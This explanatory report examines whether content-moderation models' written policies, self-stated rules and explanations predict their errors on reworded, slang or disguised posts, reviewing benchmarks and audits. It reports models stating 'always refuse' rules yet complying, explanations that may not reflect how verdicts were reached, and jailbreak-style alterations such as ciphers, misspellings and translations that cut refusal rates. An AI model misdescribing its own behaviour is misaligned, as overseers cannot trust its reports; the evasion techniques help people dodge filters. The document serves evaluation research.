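# Whether a moderation model's stated policy predicts its errors on new kinds of content

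## How language models moderate content and explain their decisions

Content moderation means checking what people post on an online service against its rules and removing or restricting posts that break them. Platforms began with keyword lists and paid reviewers, added statistical classifiers, and now increasingly use large language models, the programs behind chatbots. A language model can take a post and the rules, written in ordinary prose, as input and return a label and often a paragraph of reasons. A *moderation model* is any model that labels posts, prompts or replies as allowed or as violating a policy. Engineers usually call it a guard model when it screens a chatbot's traffic.

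The written rules and reasons seem to describe how the model behaves. This report examines whether someone who has read them can predict which posts the model will misjudge once people reword their posts, write them in slang or disguise them.

Much speech now depends on such models. Meta planned to move more than 90% of review for some content formats to AI by the end of 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026). In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts they should leave alone. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. Both accounts, which Harrison Dupré (2026) relays in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely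 Broken*, could be true, because a system can perform well on average while making many of its errors in one dialect or on one kind of joke. An auditor has to find where the errors are concentrated.

### From labelled examples to written policies

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), written at Spotify, describes the older way of building a moderation classifier. Policy staff write guidelines, human annotators use them to label posts, and engineers train the classifier on the labels. The classifier infers a boundary from what the flagged examples have in common and "never actually sees the safety policy", as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) puts it. The policy shapes the classifier only through the annotators' labels, so reading the policy is an indirect way to audit the classifier.

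Perspective API was the best-known public tool of that generation. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, offered it from 2017. A publisher sent in a comment and got back a number between 0 and 1 estimating how likely readers were to find it toxic. The service ends on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool, and offers no direct help with migration. The closure also affects the many researchers who used the scores to measure toxicity. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from it for measurement infrastructure.

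Operators replace such tools mostly for convenience. Gathering thousands of labelled examples is slow, and every policy change requires retraining, whereas an operator can edit a paragraph of instructions in minutes. Operators also want to find different things. OpenAI gives the examples of a gaming forum looking for posts about cheating and a review site looking for fake reviews. It recommends the written-policy approach where a harm is new, the domain is nuanced, or labelled samples are few. Palla and colleagues use the term *policy-as-prompt* for putting the policy text directly into the model's input instead of using a labelled dataset to teach the model the policy.

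Palla and colleagues measured how the wording of a policy affects a model's verdicts. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model from OpenAI, a policy in several wordings with nearly the same meaning, and had it judge playlist requests that moderators at a music platform had labelled. Bulleted, sectioned text gave the highest accuracy and verbose text the lowest. Two other versions, one that differed from the original in punctuation and one that was more concise, reached 78.90% and 78.97% accuracy, a difference well within chance, but produced different verdicts on some of the same requests. A person forecasting from the meaning of the policy would make the same forecast for both versions, and so would be wrong about one of them wherever the verdicts differed, however carefully they had read the policy. The experiment covers one small model on one platform, and newer models may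 be more consistent.

### One post through a moderation model

In an invented example, a neighbourhood marketplace has this rule: "Users may not offer prescription or illegal drugs for sale or trade. Posts that discuss drug use, treatment or drug news are allowed." Someone posts: "20 Adderall left over from my old prescription, five dollars each, message me."

Suppose the marketplace runs gpt-oss-safeguard, a moderation model that OpenAI released in October 2025 with open weights, so anyone can download and run it. Mozilla.ai's page *gpt-oss-safeguard* documents a set-up in which the operator puts the policy in the system message, which holds standing instructions, and gives the model the post to judge. The model first generates a *chain of thought*, or working text, which might read, "The post names a prescription stimulant, states a price and invites contact. The policy forbids offers of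 sale. The exception for discussion does not apply." The reply then ends with the word VIOLATION or SAFE. That word is the *verdict*, and the reasons before it are the *explanation*. Some systems produce the explanation after the verdict instead.

Many moderation models return a score with their verdict, often the probability that the model puts on the answer "violation", and operators set thresholds on that score to decide what happens to a post. Suppose the marketplace removes posts above 0.9, sends those between 0.6 and 0.9 to a person, and leaves the rest up. The Adderall post, with a score of 0.94, is removed, but if the upper threshold were 0.95, a person would review it first. The policy text doesn't reveal these thresholds, and they don't carry over from one model to another. According to Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, operators who move from the first to the second generation of CoPE,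 another moderation model, have to reset their thresholds because the newer model is on average more confident in its answers.

A moderation system may also run another model before the one that explains its decisions. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers on all content and sends only what they flag to Safety Reasoner, the internal predecessor of gpt-oss-safeguard. Safety Reasoner produces no explanation for a post the classifiers miss, so an auditor who works from the explanations will not learn that the post existed.

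### Three designs and what an outsider can read

Meta's Llama Guard 3 and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard have fixed categories, learned in training. Given the Adderall post, Llama Guard 3 would return "unsafe" and a category code. WildGuard, built for chatbot traffic, answers yes-or-no questions: whether the user's request is harmful, whether the assistant refused, and whether the reply is harmful. Other models of this kind add a score for each category. None of these outputs gives a reason for the decision, and the category names are little help in predicting one. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, from Artificial Analysis, prints the full prompt of one NVIDIA guard model, whose 23 categories include "Needs Caution" and "Immoral/Unethical", which are too vague to predict a verdict on borderline content.

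A second design takes the policy as input at the time of use. Examples are gpt-oss-safeguard, IBM's Granite Guardian, and CoPE, which comes from Zentropi, a company founded to build such classifiers. An outsider can read the exact rules given to the model, which is more informative than a list of names. The models differ in how much they explain their decisions. gpt-oss-safeguard exposes its whole chain of thought, Granite Guardian 4.1 can run with or without reasoning before its yes or no, and CoPE outputs a single token, 0 or 1, with no reasons. Google's ShieldGemma is harder to classify. Artificial Analysis groups it with the models that take a policy, since its prompt has a slot for a guideline, while the paper *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) groups it with those whose policies are fixed. Having a slot for a policy doesn't show that the model follows what an operator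 puts in it.

The remaining option is a general chatbot with the policy pasted into its instructions. It can provide the most explanation, because the operator can ask for a label, the number of the rule broken or a page of argument, and can also ask what rules the model applies without showing it a post. But the operator can also give too little instruction. Artificial Analysis gave two general models a one-paragraph instruction to decide whether "a text safety guardrail" should block the content. With an instruction like that, the model applies whatever standard of harm it learned in training, and no document records that standard.

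By late 2026, most new work uses the written-policy design, and the newest models of this kind no longer generate text. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026), in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, describe an emerging family of "decision models" that take a policy and return scores for predefined answers. PolicyLM, released in October by the company Musubi, is fast enough for live chat. CoPE-B-S1, released the same month, handles many policy questions in one pass and generates "zero output tokens", according to Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026). gpt-oss-safeguard remains in use, and OpenAI published ready-made policies for it in March in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). Artificial Analysis still tests Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, both from 2024, alongside newer fixed-category models such as Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard.

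Moderation rules have become easier to read, while the fastest systems no longer explain their decisions. An operator can have a second model write reasons for those decisions, but the reasons would describe the second model rather than the one that made the decisions.

### Reported accuracy

Most published results use the *F1 score*, which combines precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of flagged posts that violate the policy, and *recall* is the share of violating posts that the model flags. F1 is calculated as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a model cannot score well by flagging everything or almost nothing.

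OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that both sizes of the model reach an F1 of 82.9% on a moderation dataset OpenAI released in 2022. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts to an open chatbot, the large model reaches 79.3% and the small one 79.9%. A harder internal test supplied several policies at once and counted an answer as right only if the labels were correct under every policy. The large model scored 46.3% and the small one 43.6%, against 52.2% for Safety Reasoner and 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general model. This scoring rule produces low figures even for fairly accurate models, since a model that is right 90% of the time on each of seven policies, with independent errors, would get all seven right only 48% of the time. The specialised training added some 12 to 14 points over the untuned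 gpt-oss models on this test, but only about two and a half to four on the public datasets.

OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still beat the model, and that its reasoning is too slow and costly to run on everything a platform carries. OpenAI also reports that it put no direct optimisation pressure on the chain of thought, because it considers understanding how these models reason critical to using them well, and such pressure could teach a model to produce reasons that merely please. As a result, the chains can contain hallucinated content, including language that does not match the operator's policy. An auditor may therefore find in an explanation a rule that the marketplace never wrote. The auditor cannot tell from the text alone whether the model applied that rule, which would make the explanation valuable evidence of a coming error,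 or whether the rule had no bearing on the verdict. There are also separate grounds for doubting how far such reasoning drives verdicts at all.

Zentropi trained CoPE to label posts according to the policy it is given. In the training data, the same post appears many times with different policies, and its label changes to match each one. Chakrabarti and colleagues call this contradictory example training. One hate-speech policy might forbid microaggressions against many groups, while another forbids only violent threats against a few. A model that relies on a general sense of what hate speech looks like will fail on this data, because the right label depends on the policy. The method therefore needs policies that are clear about how each post should be labelled. The team had a language model rephrase every draft policy, then used an automated tool to label the same posts under both phrasings.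 They studied the mismatches by hand and revised the draft until the two sets of labels agreed at an F1 above 0.9.

The first CoPE model scored 91% on its developers' own hate-speech test, where GPT-4o scored 87%, ShieldGemma 80% and Llama Guard 3 74%. On Ethos, a hate-speech benchmark from outside the company, all four scored between 82% and 84%. The gap on the internal test may exist partly because CoPE's own developers built the test. It surely also exists partly because the internal policies were deliberately unusual, while public benchmarks tend to use an everyday notion of hate speech that a fixed category already captures. CoPE scored lowest on harassment, at 73%, and the developers could not tell whether the data or the subject was the cause.

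Zentropi's later figures, which cover current models, come from the company's model card and its *Our Birthday Present to the Trust & Safety Community* (2026). *Steerability* is Zentropi's measure of how well a model follows different policy stances on the same content.

| Model | Source of the rules | Words returned | Average F1 | Steerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoPE-B-S1 | supplied policy | none | – | 0.766 |
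| CoPE-B-A4B | supplied policy | none | 0.81 | 0.634 |
| GPT-5.4 | supplied policy, general model | on request | 0.78 | 0.777 |
| gpt-oss-120b | supplied policy, general model | chain of thought | 0.75 | 0.724 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | supplied policy | chain of thought | 0.75 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | supplied policy, general model | on request | 0.75 | 0.516 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | guideline slot, four trained categories | none | 0.58 | – |
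| Llama Guard 4 | fixed categories | category code | 0.52 | 0.045 |

Zentropi built the tests and sells access to the top-scoring model, so the order among the top few deserves little weight, but Llama Guard 4's last place deserves more. Its average F1 of 0.52 and steerability of 0.045 suggest that it applies policies with mediocre accuracy and hardly responds to changes in them. Its correct verdicts are mostly those on which the supplied policy and its built-in categories happen to agree. Claude Opus 4.6 and gpt-oss-120b have the same F1 but differ by 0.2 in steerability, so accuracy is a poor guide to how closely a model follows the policy. Even the strong models have trouble with complicated rules. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark run on ten frontier language models and five guard models that accept a policy, found them "far from reliable", above all where one rule depends on another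 or the policy defines a new concept.

### Errors, shifts and forecasts

All of these scores require a right answer, which depends on the policy. The Adderall post violates the marketplace's rule, but a verdict of VIOLATION would be wrong on a site that banned only illegal drugs and allowed prescription medicines. A *misclassification* is a verdict that differs from the one careful human readers of the same policy would give. Flagging an allowed post is a false positive, and passing a violating post is a false negative. One model can make both kinds of error. On Zentropi's drug policies, ShieldGemma caught every violating post, but 58% of its flags were wrong. On the violence policies, it caught about 5% of the violations.

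This definition of error works only when readers agree on how to apply the policy. If careful readers disagree, the dispute is about the policy, and there is no model error to predict. Chakrabarti and colleagues restricted their method to policies on which human labellers reach an F1 of at least 0.9 with one another, and they concede that highly subjective subjects may never qualify. Practitioners regularly face this problem. At its 2026 workshop *Does a Model Follow Your Rules?*, ROOST, a nonprofit that builds open safety tools, invited moderators to bring their own rules and asked what happens when two reasonable people interpret the same rule differently.

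A *shift* is a difference between the posts a model was built or tested on and those it now receives. Three kinds matter here, and the marketplace seller can produce all of them by paraphrasing ("My doctor over-prescribed for my ADHD and I'd part with the extra for lunch money"), using slang ("addys, 5 a pop, hmu"), or deliberately disguising the words ("@ d d 3 r a l l, five each"). A careful reader of the policy gives all three the same verdict, so any difference in the model's verdicts comes from the model. With slang, a change of speaker can also change the correct verdict, as audits of reclaimed slurs have found. People who want to evade a filter keep the spellings that get through and drop the rest, so the disguised posts that reach the site have already been selected for spellings the model misses.

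Published results provide little evidence on whether a moderation model's stated policy predicts its errors on new kinds of content. Chakrabarti and colleagues tested only US English. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, but with general-knowledge questions in a chat setting. OpenAI notes that this does not directly assess classification under a policy.

The usual remedy is to collect posts of the new kind, label them and count the errors. But new slang circulates before anyone has labelled it, and an operator can change a written policy overnight, leaving a test set whose labels follow the old rules. Operators can't rely on other people's results either, since ROOST reports a lack of reliable benchmarks for safety models, a problem that custom policies make worse. People outside the company can usually read the published rules and a user's notice of removal, but they have neither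 the traffic nor the labels. Interest in outside guidance is growing, and the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, announced research on the subject in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026).

A *forecast* is a prediction of the model's verdict or error on a given post, fixed before anyone runs the model on that post. Even a rough forecast would help an auditor decide which posts to label first. The supplied policy isn't enough to predict an error, because it only establishes the verdict a post should get. The auditor also needs some reason to expect the model to depart from the policy on that post. The obvious places to look are the rules the model states when asked and the explanations it gives for past verdicts.

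## Collecting what a model says it will do

The *stated policy* is everything in words that an auditor could use to forecast verdicts. It includes the rules the operator supplies, the rules the model says it follows when asked, and the explanations it gives for individual verdicts. The auditor has to collect all of this before running the model on the new posts, because an auditor who has already seen the results can easily fit a rule to them.

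### Saving the supplied policy

The auditor needs the exact text of the supplied policy, its date, and the version of the model that uses it. A summary is not enough, because Palla and colleagues found that punctuation alone can alter verdicts. Small differences in wording also change which posts a rule covers. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) compares the published categories of several systems. Llama Guard's self-harm category covers responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse" self-harm. OpenAI's moderation service has a separate category for a speaker who intends to self-harm, and Microsoft's Azure service covers any language "related to" self-harm. The post "I'm going to hurt myself tonight" fits the OpenAI and Azure definitions, but a literal reading of Llama Guard's wording would allow it because it doesn't encourage anyone to self-harm.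 An auditor who noted only that all three systems cover self-harm would miss this difference.

A platform's published rules may differ from the ones its moderators apply. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested general models as moderators for the social network Bluesky. Bluesky doesn't disclose the rules its human moderators follow, so the researchers used rules from Hive, whose software automates some of Bluesky's labels. An auditor who can get the moderators' actual rules can make more precise forecasts from them than from a page of community guidelines. Chakrabarti and colleagues explain that companies write these rules to leave as little room for personal judgement as possible, so that different reviewers reach the same verdict.

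### Asking the model for its rules

The auditor should ask for the model's rules in one conversation and test its verdicts in another. Within one conversation, a model can match its behaviour to the answer it has just given, but it won't have that answer in front of it when it moderates posts on a live platform. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models questionnaires about their intentions and then tasks that measured their behaviour. On a test of sycophancy, the correlation between stated intention and behaviour was 0.47 within one conversation and −0.07 across separate ones. On a test of honesty, it fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. Across all the tasks, two of the 11 models kept a reliably positive correlation when the conversations were separate.

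In the same experiment, answers to questions about a specific behaviour predicted that behaviour fairly well within a conversation, while answers to a standard personality questionnaire predicted almost nothing. An auditor will therefore learn more from asking "How do you label a post that quotes a threat in order to report it?" than from asking "How strict are you?"

The auditor should ask a moderation model how it will judge content, both with the supplied policy in the conversation and without it. The model may simply paraphrase a policy it can see, but without one it has to describe whatever standard it learned in training, which could affect its decisions on posts the policy doesn't clearly cover. Each question is worth repeating in new conversations, and the auditor should keep all the answers, since a stated rule that changes between conversations is a poor basis for a forecast. Models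 such as CoPE can't answer these questions because they return a single token.

### Storing explanations

Majumdar and colleagues asked their models for a label, a short justification and word-for-word excerpts from the policy. Excerpts are easier to analyse than free prose because a program can match each one to a numbered rule. The policy had 177 rules. Across 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already labelled, Google's Gemma 4 never cited 50.3% of the rules and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 never cited 47.5%. Some of the uncited rules may not have applied to any of the posts, but the auditor still has no evidence of how the model interprets them.

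Citations also help locate disagreements between models. When Gemma labelled a post rude and Qwen labelled it safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions to it. An auditor could use this pattern to predict further disagreement on new posts near those exceptions. A citation doesn't prove that the cited rule produced the label, so that needs a separate test.

A random sample would waste most of the auditor's effort. Human annotators judged only 2.7% of the random Bluesky posts unsafe, so 1,000 of them would contain about 27 violations. Among unlabelled posts that closely resembled ones Bluesky had labelled, the share was 34.6%. The auditor can draw extra posts from this second group, and from posts that score close to the removal threshold.

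Some explanations will be unusable. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) used a prompt that asks for a decision and then for reasons that together justify it. A small Llama model responded to one such prompt by saying that it could not generate toxic text, although the prompt had not asked for any. These replies should be recorded too, because otherwise a model that explains only its easy decisions will seem to explain more of them than it does.

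### From a vague answer to a testable rule

*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini defined hate speech as "language that attacks a person or group" over things they can't control, such as race or disability. An auditor can't tell from this definition whether Gemini would flag a tenant who writes, "My landlord told me people like me are vermin. Who can I report this to?" or a short story in which a villain uses the same insult. The auditor has to ask about exceptions, and whether fiction or a professional purpose changes the verdict.

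Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, sorts the answers into four types. The table adapts them to moderation, with invented answers.

| Rule type | The model's answer | Tenant's post | Villain's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | "I flag every such attack, without exception." | flag | flag |
| Conditional | "I flag it unless the post reports or condemns the attack." | allow | flag |
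| Adaptive (dependent on framing) | "I also make an exception for fiction." | allow | allow |
| Opaque (too vague to test) | "It depends on the context." | no forecast | no forecast |

An absolute rule implies the same verdict for every post in its category. A conditional rule implies the opposite verdict when a named condition holds, and an adaptive rule also depends on how the post presents its content. Conditional and adaptive rules are hard to tell apart. By Mittal's definitions, an exception for professional purposes makes a rule conditional and an exception for fiction makes it adaptive. Yet the paper's main example of an adaptive rule is an answer about surveillance in which GPT-4.1 makes an exception for professional and academic purposes. An auditor should therefore record the exact exception and use the rule's type only for counting.

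### Mittal's audit of four chatbots

Mittal calls the procedure the Symbolic-Neural Consistency Audit. It covers 45 categories of harm and four chatbots released in 2024 and 2025. For each category, a model had to state its default response, its conditions for refusing and for complying, and its sensitivity to framing, and then complete a one-sentence policy. The prompt also warned the model that its answers would be tested. Mittal asked the questions three times, kept the longest usable answer and had a judge model assign the rule type. Mittal concedes that the format may push models towards more absolute commitments than they would otherwise make.

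The models then received requests in fresh conversations, with no policy in the instructions. Most requests came from *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that tests whether chatbots refuse unsafe requests. Each request also appears in 20 altered forms, including slang, misspellings, persuasive appeals, ciphers and translations. Mittal used a version with 450 original requests and 9,000 altered ones. Two other benchmarks, XSTest and OR-Bench, supplied 2,424 more prompts, most of them harmless but easy to mistake for harmful. Testing the four models on all these prompts gave 47,496 observations.

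For each category, the consistency score is

consistency = (scored prompts on which the model did what its rule predicts) / (all scored prompts),

and a model's overall score is the average over the categories in which it gave a testable rule.

| Model | Absolute | Conditional | Adaptive | Opaque | Consistency | Refusals, original prompts | Refusals, altered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
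| o4-mini | 20 | 9 | 3 | 13 | 0.800 | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 | 32 | 0 | 0.545 | 67% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 0.294 | 66% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0.245 | 56% | 19% |

All four models gave the same type of rule in only five of the 45 categories. o4-mini, the only reasoning model, scored highest but gave no testable rule for 13 categories. When asked about its hate speech policy, it replied, "I'm sorry, but I can't share that." Counting those 13 categories as zero lowers its score from 0.800 to 0.568, barely above GPT-4.1's.

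Mittal counted 14,072 mismatches between the models' stated rules and their behaviour. In 82% of them, the model complied despite a stated rule of always refusing. For example, DeepSeek's stated rule was to refuse all requests for religious proselytizing, but it then wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism. All four models had the same stated rule of always refusing to give advice on poisoning animals, but their consistency in that category ranged from 0.21 for Llama to 0.72 for o4-mini.

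### What the consistency score measures

On SORRY-Bench, every type of rule predicts refusal because, Mittal reasons, the requests are plainly harmful and meet none of the conditions that would trigger an exception. The model is therefore consistent on these requests whenever it refuses, and its consistency score equals its refusal rate. All 14,072 mismatches came from these requests. Forecasting refusal every time, without asking the models about their rules, would have been exactly as accurate.

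The published numbers agree with this reading. Each category has 10 original requests and 200 altered ones. Weighting Llama's two refusal rates accordingly gives 21%, and its consistency on absolute rules is 0.214. The same calculation for o4-mini gives 76%, against 0.777. (DeepSeek's figures fit less well, apparently because fewer of its replies entered the scoring.)

The type of rule does seem to affect the score by changing which requests count. In the worked examples, Mittal scores an absolute rule on 207 requests but adaptive rules on only the 10 unaltered ones. The totals suggest that this holds throughout. GPT-4.1's 32 adaptive categories produced about 113 mismatches. At its adaptive score of 0.636, 10 requests per category would produce about 116 mismatches, while 207 per category would produce about 2,400. So GPT-4.1 probably ranks second in large part because Mittal left altered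 requests out of the scores for 71% of the model's categories. Its refusal rate over all the requests is about 25%, not far above Llama's. The study therefore can't show that a model with more nuanced rules describes itself more accurately.

Claims of absolute refusal were bad forecasts. Llama's stated policy was absolute refusal in 36 categories, but it refused only about a fifth of the requests in them. Some mismatches should not count against the models, because a request can fall outside the category the model was describing. One test of GPT-4.1's rule on burglary was a slangy question about how to persuade a neighbour that part of the neighbour's yard belongs to the user. One test of its rule on poisoning animals asked for ten endangered fishes and how to fish them, which a model could answer while still refusing every request to poison an animal. Mittal checked whether labels matched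 requests in the five lowest-scoring categories, but neither of these was among the examples given. In moderation, the auditor can avoid the problem by asking about the policy's full text instead of a category name.

The harmless prompts in XSTest and OR-Bench should have tested whether stated rules also predict how models treat harmless requests. Mittal reports no mismatches on either benchmark and concludes that the inconsistency lies with clearly harmful requests. But by Mittal's own logic, an absolute rule predicts refusal even on XSTest's safe prompts, and DeepSeek, with absolute rules in 34 categories, refused only 38% of XSTest. Since DeepSeek answered so many prompts, the absence of mismatches more likely means that these prompts were hardly scored. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about false positives.

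The steep fall in refusals on altered requests also depends on how Mittal detected a refusal. A program searched each reply for 48 phrases such as "I cannot" and counted a substantive reply without any of them as compliance. A confused answer to a request in cipher could therefore count as compliance, as could a refusal in Tamil if the phrases were all in English. Xie and colleagues count a reply as compliance only if its content helps with the request. *PsychoSafe* (2026) used the same kinds of alteration with a different scorer and found a much less uniform effect. The model it tested complied with 0.5% of requests in one cipher and 4.7% in another, apparently because it couldn't decode them reliably. French and Chinese translations barely changed its compliance, while Tamil raised it to 34.7%. These results can't correct Mittal's figures because they come from a different model, but they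 are a good reason to trust the direction of the fall more than its size.

The labels have another problem besides phrase matching. Mittal reached all four models through Microsoft's Azure service, whose content filter blocked some requests before the model answered. Mittal counted those blocks as refusals, so o4-mini's score partly reflects Azure's filter.

DeepSeek-V3.1 assigned the rule types and settled the ambiguous replies. Mittal describes it as external to the four models under evaluation, but it is one of them. A second judge, GPT-4o, agreed with 156 of its 180 rule types and found no sign that DeepSeek had favoured itself. Most of the disagreements concerned o4-mini. GPT-4o reclassified 13 of that model's absolute rules as too vague to test, so o4-mini may have failed to state a testable rule far more often than the table shows. GPT-4o didn't recheck the ambiguous replies, which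 matter more to a score that tracks refusals. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 open-weight models, found that estimates of harmful compliance depend strongly on the judge when replies are borderline.

The main difference is that Mittal studied chatbots deciding whether to help, while a moderation model decides whether someone else's post breaks a rule. A chatbot that declines to write an insult may still fail to recognise one. Moderation models are also usually given a written policy, which Mittal's chatbots were not. Mittal's percentages therefore don't apply to moderation models, but it is reasonable to infer that a moderation model's claim that it "always" acts a certain way should also be tested on reworded posts.

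### Asking models that label posts

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, come closest to asking a moderation model what its policy is. They asked nine general-purpose models to describe in their own words what makes content toxic, then had them label posts from six datasets, each with its own definition of toxicity. To compare a model's description with a dataset's definition, they converted both texts into lists of numbers that represent meaning and measured how close the lists were.

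Closer descriptions went with more accurate labels. After the researchers removed differences in difficulty between datasets, the correlation was 0.41 over 54 pairs of model and dataset, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.62. The correlation stayed positive when the prompt included the dataset's definition. The squared correlation suggests that the descriptions account for about a sixth of the remaining variation in accuracy. This is useful to an operator choosing between models, especially as collecting the descriptions takes a handful of prompts and no labelled posts.

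The method is much less useful for finding individual errors, because it gives one number for a model and a dataset and can't pick out the posts the model will misjudge. Two definitions can be close in overall meaning and still differ on the one exception that decides how a post is classified. Casanova and colleagues also tried more detailed questions, which named the setting and asked what does *not* count as toxic, but the answers predicted accuracy less well than answers to the plain question. None of the nine models tested was built specifically for moderation, as gpt-oss-safeguard was, so the experiment still needs to be run on models of that kind.

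Models predict their own behavior better when the question is about one specific input. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four chatbots whether they would refuse a given request, then sent them the same request in a fresh conversation. The accuracy of their predictions ranged from 80.0% for Llama 3.1 405B to 95.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Many of the requests were clearly safe or clearly harmful, which made the task easier. On requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, accuracy fell to between 56% and 79%. An auditor gains little from this method, because asking a model to predict its verdict on a post takes about as much effort as getting the verdict.

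An auditor could instead ask the model where its decision boundary lies. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had seven models make yes-or-no predictions from a few facts, such as whether a person of a given age and education earned over $50,000. The researchers then asked each model to change the facts so that its own prediction would flip. With no limit on the size of the change, the models nearly always succeeded, but they changed the facts more than necessary, often pushing each one to its extreme. When asked for the smallest change that would flip the prediction, their success rate at flipping it on the income task fell from 97% to 36%. Across all tasks, they found the true smallest change about 15% of the time. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) likewise found that models' predictions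 often don't match their own accounts of what would change them.

In moderation, the equivalent question is which small edit would turn a flagged post into an allowed one. Mayne and colleagues did not test this on posts, but an auditor can check any answer by running the edited post in a fresh conversation. If the model's answer is that removing the price would make the Adderall post acceptable, but it still flags the post without the price, the auditor knows not to base a forecast on that answer.

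## Turning a stated policy into a forecast of errors

An auditor might use the marketplace's policy and the model's past explanations to predict that the model will allow the post "addys, 5 a pop, hmu". To predict an error, the auditor also has to judge that the policy forbids the post. The auditor therefore predicts both the model's verdict and the verdict careful human readers would reach, and forecasts an error only where the two differ.

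If a moderation model is right about 90% of posts, an observer who assumes it is always right will predict 90% of its verdicts but none of its errors. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained small, readable models to imitate individual labellers from their past labels alone. When the labellers were language models, the imitations matched more than 80% of their labels. But an imitation reproduces a labeller's mistakes along with its correct labels, so an auditor still needs the right answers to tell them apart.

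### Three sources of error

A moderation model can misjudge a post because the policy has a gap, because the model fails to apply a clear rule, or because it misreads the post. This division is an inference from what a model has to do to reach a verdict, not from a count of real errors. A single bad verdict can have more than one cause.

The marketplace's rule forbids offers "for sale or trade", so it doesn't cover a post that says, "Leftover Adderall, free to whoever collects it." A model that flags "Has anyone switched from Adderall to Ritalin?" fails to apply the policy's clear exception for discussion, perhaps because it learned in training to treat drug names as suspicious. A model that takes "addys" to mean addresses misreads the post, so it would allow the post even if it applied the policy perfectly.

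| Source of error | What the policy text can reveal | What past explanations can reveal | What only a test can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in the policy | where the wording runs out | how the model filled similar gaps | how it fills a new gap |
| Clear rule not applied | little, except where a rule departs from the everyday idea of the harm | a rule the operator never wrote, or an exception the model ignores | whether the model also ignores the rule on changed posts |
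| Misread post | almost nothing | a wrong account of what a past post meant | whether the model understands new wording |

Slang and disguised spellings change the words of a post but not the rule, so most of the errors they add are probably misreadings. The policy text is least useful for predicting errors of this kind. The model's past explanations are more useful if they match how it decides, but they don't cover words it has never encountered.

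Even a gap in the policy doesn't always lead to an error. Huang (2024) points out in *Content Moderation by LLM* that a missing rule can be easier to handle than a vague one, because moderators can fall back on the principle that whatever a policy doesn't forbid is allowed. If careful readers all apply that principle to the post offering free Adderall, the right label is "allowed" and a model that flags the post is wrong. If half of them consider giving drugs away a kind of trade, the label is disputed and neither verdict counts as an error.

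### Finding gaps before running the model

*Policy Over Purpose* (2026) observes that rules in ordinary language can't anticipate every case, so the model has to settle the questions they leave open as it labels. The best evidence on whether a reader can identify those questions in advance comes from outside content moderation.

Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, audited the policies in a benchmark for AI customer-service agents. Cao checked whether each clause covered the situation, dealt with edge cases, combined clearly with other clauses and relied on anything unstated. Cao found 17 gaps in an airline's and a retailer's policies before looking at what any agent had done. Five of them, all in the airline's policy, later showed up in failed tasks. One clause let agents offer compensation "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling" a booking. Agents treated the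 change or cancellation as a precondition and withheld the compensation. The answer key did not require a change or cancellation, and all 12 runs of one task failed. The other 12 gaps may be harmless, or the benchmark's tasks may never have involved them. For the retailer, the software blocked the actions on which the policy was unclear.

Agents completed 37% of the seven affected airline tasks and 51% of the rest. Part of that difference comes from Cao's method, which counted a task as affected only if an agent had failed it at least once.

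Prediction markets, where people bet on events and can dispute how a bet is settled, give mixed evidence. In *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?*, Hall and Paschal (2026) had GPT-4.1 score the rules of 10,000 bets for ten kinds of unclear wording, then trained a statistical model on the scores and the record of disputes. Given one disputed bet and one undisputed bet, the statistical model picked out the disputed one about three times in four. The strongest warning signs were a vague central question, doubt about who or what counted, and no named source for settling the bet. Hall and Paschal caution that GPT-4.1's training data may have included information about some of the disputes.

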